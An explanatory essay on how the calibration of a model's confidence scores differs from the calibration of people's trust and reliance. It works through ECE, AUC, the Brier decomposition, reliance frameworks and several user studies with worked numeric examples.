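# Calibrated model confidence and calibrated human trust: why one does not guarantee the other

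## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated, and for a person's trust to be calibrated?

A source is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster's predictions are calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Machine-learning models also produce probabilities, and computer scientists have developed ways to test and correct them. In a separate line of research, which developed around autopilots and industrial control systems, a person's trust in a machine is called calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

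Model calibration and trust calibration both matter when someone takes advice from a model. A doctor sees a suggested diagnosis marked "90%", or a student reads a chatbot's answer with no number attached, and each has to decide whether to rely on it. Whether improving the calibration of a model's confidence also improves people's decisions is an empirical question. Asking it clearly requires separate definitions for the model's confidence, the belief a person forms, and what the person then does.

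### When a model is calibrated

A model's confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is correct. Many classifiers output this probability directly, but researchers have to extract it from a language model. On a multiple-choice question, they can take the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D as its next piece of text and rescale them to add up to one. On an open question, they can feed the model's answer back in, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability the model assigns to "true". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods.

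Most deep-learning work follows the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p is correct, whatever p is:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions it makes with 0.8 confidence should be right. Calibration describes groups of answers, so a single wrong answer given at 80% confidence is not evidence of miscalibration, since 20 in every 100 such answers should be wrong.

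No real model meets the definition exactly, and no finite test could confirm that one did, because confidence can take any value and a test may include only one answer at 0.8137. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its share of correct answers. Plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin gives a reliability diagram, in which a calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a few answers.

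Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. A score of zero is perfect.

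Take a model that answers 100 questions, half of them with 90% confidence and half with 60%.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.05. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so the model would also have scored 0.05 if it had been underconfident, with all 50 of its 90% answers correct. When the worst case matters more than the average, researchers sometimes report the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

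*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still teaches ECE and the reliability diagram as the way to check a model's confidence. They became popular because neural networks needed checking. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a small older network, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

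Poor calibration is often easy to fix by fitting a simple correction on data the model has not seen and applying it to every later score. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) did this for a network that predicts rain in Australia. Its ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while its accuracy stayed just under 80%.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) notes that psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity and forecasters call it resolution. The common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every correct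 answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The example has 70 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 800 of them and the lower in 300, and the other 1,000 are ties. The AUC is 0.62. If we relabel every 90% answer as 80%, the ECE drops to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.62 because the order of the answers doesn't change. More generally, Li and Steyvers say that a correction after training can often improve calibration, whereas better discrimination typically requires changes to the model's architecture or training.

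AUC can measure how well a confidence score separates correct from incorrect answers, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to believe a given answer. Machine-learning papers more often use it to describe how well a score separates positive from negative labels, such as rainy days from dry ones. A score can do well on the second measure and no better than chance on the first. For example, a calibrated forecaster might give a 90% chance of rain on 50 days and a 10% chance on another 50. It rains on 45 days in the first group and 5 in the second, so the AUC for rain against no rain is 0.90. But read as yes-or-no predictions, all 100 forecasts carry the same 90% confidence, whether in "rain" or in "dry". Confidence therefore doesn't distinguish the ten wrong predictions from the 90 correct ones, and the AUC for correct against incorrect is 0.5.

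### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The definitions for human trust go back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that begins with cases where people trusted machines too much or too little. Pilots did not take over from the autopilot as it flew their Airbus A320 into the ground. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. But operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them.

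Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Earlier writers had called trust an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and even a kind of behaviour. Lee and See separated these using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour it can lead to.

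Trust alone does not determine whether a person uses a system. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Another may have little faith in it but use it anyway because they have even less faith in themselves. Definitions of trust still vary. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it as willingness to accept vulnerability, which Lee and See would class as an intention rather than trust. Under either definition, trust is different from acting on the advice.

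In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated readiness to rely on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). It accounted for about 18% of the variation.

In the rain experiment by Nizri and colleagues, 150 people saw probabilities of rain from one of five versions of a forecasting system, with 30 people per version. After each forecast, they said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity and how much they trusted the model. Reported trust was about the same for all five versions, but one version's users made decisions that followed the predictions more closely than anyone else's. That version displayed calibrated probabilities that the researchers had adjusted for the way people misjudge probabilities. Asking only about trust would have missed this difference.

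### When trust is calibrated

Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal too. The machine's capability runs along the horizontal axis and the person's trust up the vertical. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Above it is overtrust, which leads to misuse, meaning reliance on the machine where it is not up to the job. Below it is distrust, which leads to disuse, the rejection of a machine that would have helped. (Anyone comparing this with a reliability diagram should watch the axes. Overconfidence sits below the line there, and overtrust sits above it here.)

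They add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a machine goes from mediocre to excellent and the user's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how much trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole. A person with high specificity might trust a navigation aid on motorways but doubt it in a town centre.

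Later researchers mostly kept the core idea. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) defines calibrated trust as perceived trustworthiness that matches actual trustworthiness, and surveys 96 studies that tried to achieve it. It included only studies that measured trust, specified how capable the system was, and compared the two. This excluded experiments that found only that an explanation raised people's trust, because no one can tell whether such an increase is an improvement without knowing how good the system is.

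An attitude rated on a seven-point scale is hard to compare with an accuracy of 70%. Researchers can instead ask for the belief underlying the attitude, as the probability that a particular answer is correct. This probability is the user's perceived reliability, and it has the same units as the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues asked people for this probability and scored it with the same ECE and AUC formulas they used for the models, and people did worse than the models on both.

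One can compute calibration for a person too. Suppose a user believes that each of the same 100 answers is 90% likely to be right. All 100 fall into a single bin, with a mean belief of 90% and an accuracy of 70%, so the user's calibration error is 0.20, four times the model's 0.05. Their AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

A second user, who has learned that the model is right 70% of the time and applies that figure to every answer, has a calibration error of zero but also an AUC of 0.5. Their trust is calibrated only on average, because they know how often the model is right but not which answers to doubt. The model's own calibration error and AUC don't determine either user's.

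### When reliance is appropriate

Reliance is easy to observe, but it is harder to say when a person *ought* to rely on a model, and researchers disagree. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three definitions of appropriate reliance in use.

Ten of the studies use the traditional definition, under which reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. The weakness of this definition is that it counts people as relying well on the model even if they would have given the same answer without it. Another ten studies therefore use a definition that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. It measures whether people with a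 wrong answer switch to the model's right one, and whether people with a right answer keep it when the model is wrong. The last two studies examine how far the technology influences people toward better or worse decisions than they would have made alone.

All three depend on whether the answer turned out to be right, as does the appropriate-reliance score in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). In that study, adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), which gives no sign that explanations made them better at spotting mistakes.

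Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that grading reliance by its outcome is a mistake. Suppose a person gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time and an AI system gets it right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the system on a question it happens to get wrong, that reliance is inappropriate under an outcome-based definition, which seems absurd. Or suppose two loan applications are identical, the system predicts repayment for both, and one borrower defaults. Under the same definition, it was appropriate to follow the advice for one application but not the other, even though the advice and evidence were the same.

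Their alternative is to grade the strategy. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the model in cases where it can be expected to do better than they would, and not in others. This leaves open what information the expectation should be based on. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. A beginner who doesn't know this has no reason to override it, and it would be odd to fault them for that. Appropriate reliance in this sense always depends on the information the person has.

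Suppose the user in this example would get 65% of the questions right alone, whatever the model's confidence, and makes mistakes independently of the model. If they know the model's record, their best policy is to follow the model when its confidence is 90%, since those answers are right 80% of the time, and to keep their own answer when its confidence is 60%. They can then expect 72.5 correct answers out of 100, compared with 70 if they always follow the model and 65 if they never do. Li and Steyvers use the term "switch point" for the confidence level at which a person should change from their own answer to the model's. Of the 50 answers this user follows, ten will be wrong, and an outcome-based score counts those ten against the user even though they had no better choice.

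Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize the strategic view in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI system's recommendation when it differs from the person's own decision. The appropriate level is that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. People over-rely if they are above that level and under-rely if they are below it.

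A person can follow the model in the right number of disagreements and still do badly by choosing the wrong ones. The framework therefore splits the shortfall from the ideal into the loss from relying on the model too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell when to follow it. Much of the motivation is practical, because a count of wrong answers accepted doesn't show what kind of help a person needs. Someone who misjudges the system's accuracy may only need to be told what it is, while someone who judges it correctly but ignores that judgment needs some other kind of help.

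### From the model's number to the user's act

Steyvers and colleagues illustrate their method with a multiple-choice question on which a model picks answer C. The correct answer is A. The case is invented, but it contains four things that ordinary talk about "confidence" and "trust" tends to merge:

- Model confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Here it is 0.46.
- Displayed confidence is what the user gets to see or read of that probability. It might be a percentage, a label such as "high", or a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". In this case the user sees only an explanation of why the answer is C.
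- Perceived reliability is the user's own probability that the answer is right. After reading the explanation, the user puts it at 0.95.
- The act of relying is what the user does next, which would be to submit C.

Model calibration is a property of model confidence, or of displayed confidence if the user sees a number that someone could check against outcomes. Calibrated trust is a property of perceived reliability, and appropriate reliance is a property of the user's action. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) calculation includes the 0.46 but not the 0.95 or the submitted answer.

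## Why are the two so often treated as one, and where does the inference break?

Researchers tested people's calibration long before they tested a neural network's. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, argued that every weather forecast should carry a number showing how sure the forecaster was. He had rated 1,951 of his own predictions this way. Of those he rated "almost certain", 98.5% came true, compared with 78.7% of those he rated "doubtful". *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1976 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, starts its history with him.

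Earlier authors had called the property realism, reliability, external validity or appropriateness of confidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues called it calibration and defined it for people, and Guo and colleagues later applied the same definition to classifiers. Guo and colleagues credit the usual score, expected calibration error (ECE), to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, but Adams and Adams graded people with the same formula in 1961. For the reliability diagram, Guo and colleagues cite a 1983 paper on evaluating forecasters by the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg.

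Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were using the word "calibration" by the 1980s. Lee and See trace calibrated trust to a 1987 article by Muir on trust and the design of decision aids. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, also credits Muir with the idea that trust should correspond exactly to what a system can do. The two traditions also share the word "resolution". The meteorologist Allan Murphy used it in 1973 for how well a forecaster sorts events into groups with different outcomes, long before Lee and See applied it to trust.

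The shared vocabulary makes sense, because a user who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right is making the same kind of judgment that Cooke made about rain. But when the model also assigns the answer a confidence score, the answer has two probabilities, and either can be calibrated without the other.

### From good scores to trusted answers

Papers about models often pass from one to the other in a sentence. For Guo and colleagues, a good confidence score is useful because it helps "to establish trustworthiness with the user". Their support for this was that people have a natural intuition for probabilities, and they cited Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*

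Cosmides and Tooby argue for something narrower in that paper, that people reason well about probability when the information comes as frequencies, such as 9 cases out of 10. They took a problem on which people often ignore how common a condition is and reworded it in frequencies. 76% of their subjects then reasoned correctly, and 92% did so in the best-performing version. They also argue that a mind built to handle frequencies would find the probability of a single event hard to interpret, and "90%" next to one answer is such a probability. Their findings would better support a display that reads "of 100 answers marked like this one, 90 are right". Calibration would make that sentence true, so it does matter on their account, but the paper only weakly supports the idea that people will read a bare percentage correctly.

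Steyvers and colleagues open with a stronger claim about large language models (LLMs): "To earn human trust, LLMs must be well calibrated". This can't be right as a description of how trust arises, because their own participants overestimated how often the models' answers were correct, and so trusted the models more than was warranted. The rest of the paper is much more careful. It measures the gap between a model's confidence and what people believe about its answers, which would be unnecessary if calibrating the model were enough to calibrate people's trust.

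The same step appears in *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models interpret images from the life sciences. It values calibrated uncertainty as a way to know when a model's responses "can be trusted". Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Accuracy among answers with high ratings was at most 30%, which *VIALS* describes as severe miscalibration. Strictly speaking, a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues made this objection to a 1958 experiment in which listeners rated their confidence on a six-point scale of phrases. Still, high ratings on answers that are wrong at least 70% of the time would mislead anyone who took them seriously.

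*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studies how people rely on AI systems and what would help them do it better. In a trivia tournament, 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either people or AI alone. But they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI suggestion, and in 1.7% of cases a wrong one misled them. When a team and an AI system disagreed, choosing between them by the system's confidence did little better than chance. The paper recommends calibrated confidence as one of several remedies.

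Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call the demand for calibrated confidence "the conventional wisdom" and cite seven works that express it. They argue against it but also state the conditions under which it is correct.

### When the inference holds

Suppose that relying on a correct answer gains one unit, relying on an incorrect one loses six, and not relying has no effect. If the answer is correct with probability p, relying has an expected value of p − 6(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 6/7, or about 86%. A program can apply this rule by accepting every answer whose confidence is above 86% and sending the rest to a person. If the model is calibrated, the program gains an average of 0.3 units on each answer given with 90% confidence. If the model is overconfident and those answers are right only 80% of the time,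 the program still accepts them and loses an average of 0.4 units on each.

The best argument for treating the two as one is a strong one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that if a yes-or-no decision depends only on the model's confidence, and that confidence is calibrated, no rule does better than a threshold. The right threshold depends on the stakes, but the result holds whenever the decision that matches the outcome is the better one. A cautious hospital and a relaxed photo app can therefore use the same calibrated confidence equally well, with different thresholds and without knowing how the model works.

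Much of the software that uses confidence scores works like the cascades that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes. A cheap, fast model handles a case if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a more expensive one. Overconfident scores let the cheap model's mistakes on hard cases through unnoticed, while underconfident scores make the operator pay for the expensive model on easy cases.

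Lichtenstein and colleagues had a similar use in mind. They were writing for decision analysts, who asked an expert for a probability and put it into a calculation. They called calibration "critical for optimal decision-making" because a bad probability would spoil even the best analysis. In a decision analysis, as in a cascade, 0.9 enters the calculation as 0.9, so the inference from calibrated scores to good reliance is sound. The inference becomes doubtful when a person reads the number and decides without a calculation.

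### Where it breaks

Suppose the display shows the model's confidence unchanged. Write c for the displayed confidence, a(c) for the share of answers displayed with confidence c that are correct, and v(c) for the user's perceived reliability when they see c. For example, v(0.9) = 0.79 means that the user sees "90%" and believes the answer is 79% likely to be right. Adding and subtracting c gives

v(c) − a(c) = [v(c) − c] + [c − a(c)]

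The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, which is the triangle inequality. Averaging over all the answers therefore gives

average |v(c) − a(c)| ≤ average |v(c) − c| + average |c − a(c)|

On the left is the user's error, meaning the average gap between what they believe and how often the model is right. On the right are the reading gap, between the number on the screen and what the user takes from it, and the model's calibration error. (ECE estimates the calibration error, and can come out too low when a wide bin mixes overconfident answers with underconfident ones.)

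When the user takes the model's confidence numbers at face value, as a program that applies a threshold to them does, the reading gap is zero and the user's error equals the model's calibration error. When the model is perfectly calibrated, the user's error equals the reading gap, so it is zero only if the user takes the numbers at face value.

Now take a user who reads 90% as 79%, which is roughly what one common model of how people weigh probabilities predicts.

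| | Displayed confidence | Share correct | User's belief | Model's calibration error | Reading gap | User's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 90% | 90% | 79% | 0 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| Overconfident model | 90% | 80% | 79% | 10 points | 11 points | 1 point |

With the calibrated model, the user is 11 points off even though the model's calibration is perfect, so calibration is not sufficient for calibrated trust. It isn't necessary either. With the overconfident model, the user is only 1 point off, because they discount the number by almost exactly as much as the model inflates it. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the error, 21 points in this case, and the actual error can be smaller because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

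Correcting a model's calibration can make a user's belief less accurate. Suppose an engineer notices that the overconfident model's 90% answers are right 80% of the time and relabels them "80%". The model's calibration error falls from 10 points to zero. But if the user keeps subtracting 11 points from the model's stated confidence, their belief drops from 79% to 69% and their error rises from 1 point to 11.

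Recalibration can also help. If another user reads the overconfident 90% as 95%, the two errors add up to 15 points. Relabelling the answers "80%" would leave that user only 5 points off if they again added 5 points. Whether better calibration helps depends on which way people misread the number, and that can vary between people and displays. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may overtrust a precise number "even when aggregate calibration is good", which is the opposite of the discounting in the table. The warning appears in a list of limitations, and the paper doesn't measure the effect.

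Users differ in how much they discount a model's confidence, which is also a reason to prefer a calibrated score when nobody knows who will read it. If a model reports 90% confidence but is right about 80% of the time, a user who subtracts 10 points ends up with the right belief, while a user who accepts the score is misled. A calibrated score at least gives the right belief to anyone who learns to take it at face value.

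Better training doesn't close the reading gap. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, from MIT EECS, describes RLCR, a training method that penalizes a model for the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. RLCR's developers proved that this type of reward produces models that are both accurate and well calibrated. The proof covers the model's stated confidence c and its accuracy a(c), but not v(c), which depends on the reader.

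### What the inequality leaves out

Even a user with zero error may rely on the model poorly, because the inequality leaves out discrimination. If a model displays 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time, a user who believes the number has zero error but can't tell which answers to check.

One question in the trivia tournament asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Calibrating each system separately could help here, because one system's answers at 93% may be right less often than the other's at 87%, and calibration would put both scores on the same scale. Within a single system, though, a correction that keeps the scores in the same order does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The near-chance result that Gor and colleagues report for disagreements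 is a failure of discrimination, which calibration alone may not fix.

The inequality also assumes that the user's belief depends only on the displayed number. An example that Cosmides and Tooby adapt from the mathematician Richard von Mises shows why this assumption can fail. Suppose that 4% of women aged 35 to 50 get breast cancer in a given year, as do 22% of women aged 45 to 90 whose mothers had it. Mrs. X is 49 and her mother had breast cancer, so she belongs to both groups. A model that uses only age and displays 4% for every woman aged 35 to 50 is perfectly calibrated. A doctor who knows about Mrs. X's mother has good reason to believe Mrs. X's risk is higher, but the inequality would count that difference as a reading gap.

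Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out that this kind of extra knowledge is one of the main reasons to have a person make the decision rather than automate it. Their argument for a simple threshold requires the decision to be based on the score alone, so it doesn't apply in many of the cases where people most want a human involved. What users already believe can also do harm. In the tournament, when one of the two AI teammates agreed with a team's wrong first answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

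Finally, users act on their beliefs, and the stakes determine whether an error in belief matters. The user in the earlier example believes 79% when the calibrated model is right 90% of the time. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, relying on any answer above 50% is worthwhile, so the user relies on the answer and the 11-point error makes no difference. If a wrong answer loses six times as much, the threshold is 86%, and the user turns down answers that would gain 0.3 units each on average. With the overconfident model, the same belief keeps the user from relying on answers that would lose 0.4 units each on average.

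People also sometimes have to decide whether to rely on a system before it has given an answer or a confidence score. In another part of the tournament, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer on its own, and the team's only control was to mute it in advance for the rest of the game. Teams based that decision mainly on its recent accuracy. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of the mutings came later than they would have with perfect foresight, when the system might already have lost the team points.

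## What can a well-calibrated score fail to tell its user?

Two models answer the same questions, and each gets 70% of them right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence. Model B gives half of its answers 95% confidence and the other half 45%, and each half is right at its stated rate. Both models are perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

Suppose a user working alone has a 60% chance of getting any given question right. With A, the user sees 70% every time, follows every answer, and gets 70% right. With B, the user follows the 95% answers and ignores the 45% ones, which gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 77.5%. Both models have the same accuracy and ECE, but this user scores 7.5 percentage points higher with B. The AUC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers does differ, at 0.5 for A and 0.80 for B.

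A's score is true, but a single line in the manual could replace it. How much B's score adds depends on how good the user is:

| User's accuracy alone | Best result with A | Best result with B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 96% | 96% | 96% |

The weakest user should follow every answer from either model, and the strongest should follow none. The user who gets 80% right alone is more accurate overall than either model. This user gains nothing from A but gains 7.5 percentage points from B by following only the answers it scores at 95%.

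The stakes also matter. When a wrong answer loses six times what a right one gains, none of A's answers reach the 86% confidence needed to justify relying on them, so its user never does. Half of B's answers reach it, and relying on those gains an average of 0.65 units per answer.

### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score captures this difference in a single number. It is the average squared gap between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

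Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (cₖ − aₖ)²
- Resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (aₖ − ā)²
- Uncertainty = ā × (1 − ā)

Here nₖ is the number of answers with confidence cₖ, aₖ is the share of them that are right, n is the total number of answers, and ā is the model's overall accuracy. Reliability is calibration error with the gaps squared, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution is how much accuracy varies across confidence levels.

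The table adds model C, which gives the same answers as B but is overconfident. C shows 99% where B shows 95%, and 70% where B shows 45%.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.1475 | 0 |
| C | 0.032 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.180 | 0.145 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the average rate, and that a useful forecast should beat it. A is such a forecaster. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines language models that grade other models' answers, uses the Brier score as a main measure partly because it keeps an uninformative constant score from looking good just by matching the average.

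ECE ranks A above C, but the Brier score reverses the order. Which ranking is right depends on the user. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that AUC is less useful for deployment than calibration, because a model can inflate all its scores by the same amount without changing its AUC. C shows why this criticism is fair. A user who gets 60% right alone and takes C's scores at face value never sees one below 70%, so they follow every answer and get 70% right, as they would with A.

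But a user who learns C's record can reach 77.5%, and an engineer can turn C into B by relabelling its two numbers. Relabelling doesn't improve A, which has only one number.

### Do real models come apart like this?

Better-calibrated scores are often also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. Models with lower expected calibration error (ECE) also had higher AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Results ranged from GPT-5.2 (ECE 0.08, AUC 0.88) to Qwen3-30B (ECE 0.17, AUC 0.74).

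*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating whether a reasoning model's final answer is right, using 347,496 worked answers from six models. No method had both the best AUC and the best ECE. The best AUC (0.672) came from methods that read the text of the reasoning, and the best ECE (0.148) came from methods that modelled its structure. In early trials, tuning for AUC alone often produced very poor calibration.

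In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident on medical questions (ECE 0.331) but separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well (AUC 0.811). GPT-6 Luna had a much better ECE, about 0.05 in one language and 0.06 in the other, but made only four errors in each language, too few to measure discrimination. Setting aside every answer below 90% confidence caught three of the four Spanish errors, along with 34 correct answers. When a model is nearly always right, a low ECE is easy to get and is weak evidence that the score will flag the rare mistake.

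### What better discrimination is worth to people

Li and Steyvers used a mathematical model to predict how much a user should gain from discrimination, then tested the prediction. The model comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well a noisy signal separates two states. Here the signal is the AI's confidence, and the two states are "the AI is right" and "the AI is wrong".

They put confidence on a log-odds scale, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread σ. The mean is μ₁ for right answers and a lower value, μ₀, for wrong ones. The distance between the curves, d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ, gives an AUC of Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is 0.5 when d is 0 and the curves coincide, and 0.99 when d is about 3.3.

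The user follows the AI above the switch point and keeps their own answer below it. If they are right with probability h alone and the AI is right with probability θ, their final accuracy is

h × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (logit h − logit θ) / d − d / 2. The first square bracket is the share of cases in which the AI's confidence falls below the switch point. The user answers those and gets a share h of them right. The final term is the share of cases in which the AI is right and the user follows it.

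The formula has no term for calibration. Li and Steyvers assume an ideal user who knows how often the AI is right at each confidence level, so inflated scores only move the switch point. For any value of d, one can construct perfectly calibrated scores by setting σ equal to d and centring the curves at logit θ + d²/2 and logit θ − d²/2. A user who learns that a model is calibrated therefore learns nothing about d.

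In the experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and picked the most common colour. They rated their confidence, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. Each person did 100 trials with one of five assistants and saw the correct answer after every trial. The last column below shows the formula's result for an accuracy of 0.55, the participants' average before advice.

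| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With AI accuracy fixed at 0.66, people's final accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.78 as AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.99, which is most of the benefit the formula predicts. People can slightly exceed this prediction because the formula treats them as equally sure of every answer, while a real person can keep the answers they feel sure of. Higher AUC also made people with AI advice more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided score.

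The last assistant was right only 55% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves, but its users finished at 0.78, level with users of the best other assistant. Li and Steyvers found that it helped significantly more than the three assistants that were more accurate but had lower AUCs. Its tie with the fourth slightly overstates how much it helped, since its users started four points ahead, and the formula puts it five points behind.

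I would be careful about carrying the size of the effect over to real systems.

 

An AUC of 0.99 is far above the 0.74 to 0.88 that Dai and Wang measured, and final accuracy was six points higher at an AUC of 0.89 than at 0.50. Participants also got feedback after every trial, so they could learn how reliable each confidence level was, and few chatbot users have that chance. An assistant with an AUC of 0.5 can be calibrated only if it always displays the same number. If its scores varied, they were miscalibrated as well as uninformative. The statistical analysis includes AUC but no measure of calibration.

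### An experiment on "calibration" that tested discrimination

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports apparently strong evidence for calibration itself. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, they saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence and could revise their answer. Advice with well-calibrated confidence raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with miscalibrated confidence raised it by 2.

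The result depends on what "calibrated" means. Fregosi and colleagues count advice as calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Of the 20 puzzles, 8 had calibrated advice, 7 had miscalibrated advice, and 5 had advice with medium confidence.

The puzzle study's definition of calibration differs from the one used in ECE. Model B is perfectly calibrated in the ECE sense, but 5% of its 95% answers are wrong and 45% of its 45% answers are right, so a quarter of its answers would count as miscalibrated under the puzzle study's definition. To have none, a model would have to be always right when confident and always wrong when unconfident, which is perfect discrimination. The AUC is 1 among the 8 "calibrated" puzzles and 0 among the 7 "miscalibrated" ones. Fregosi and colleagues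 come close to saying that their definition describes discrimination when they equate miscalibrated scores with poor metacognitive sensitivity, another name for poor discrimination.

Their data therefore show that people rely on confidence labels, which helps when the labels give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones and hardly helps when they do the reverse. This fits the dots experiment, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that designers should calibrate their systems' confidence, at least not with a standard correction, which can't swap the confidence of a wrong answer with that of a right one.

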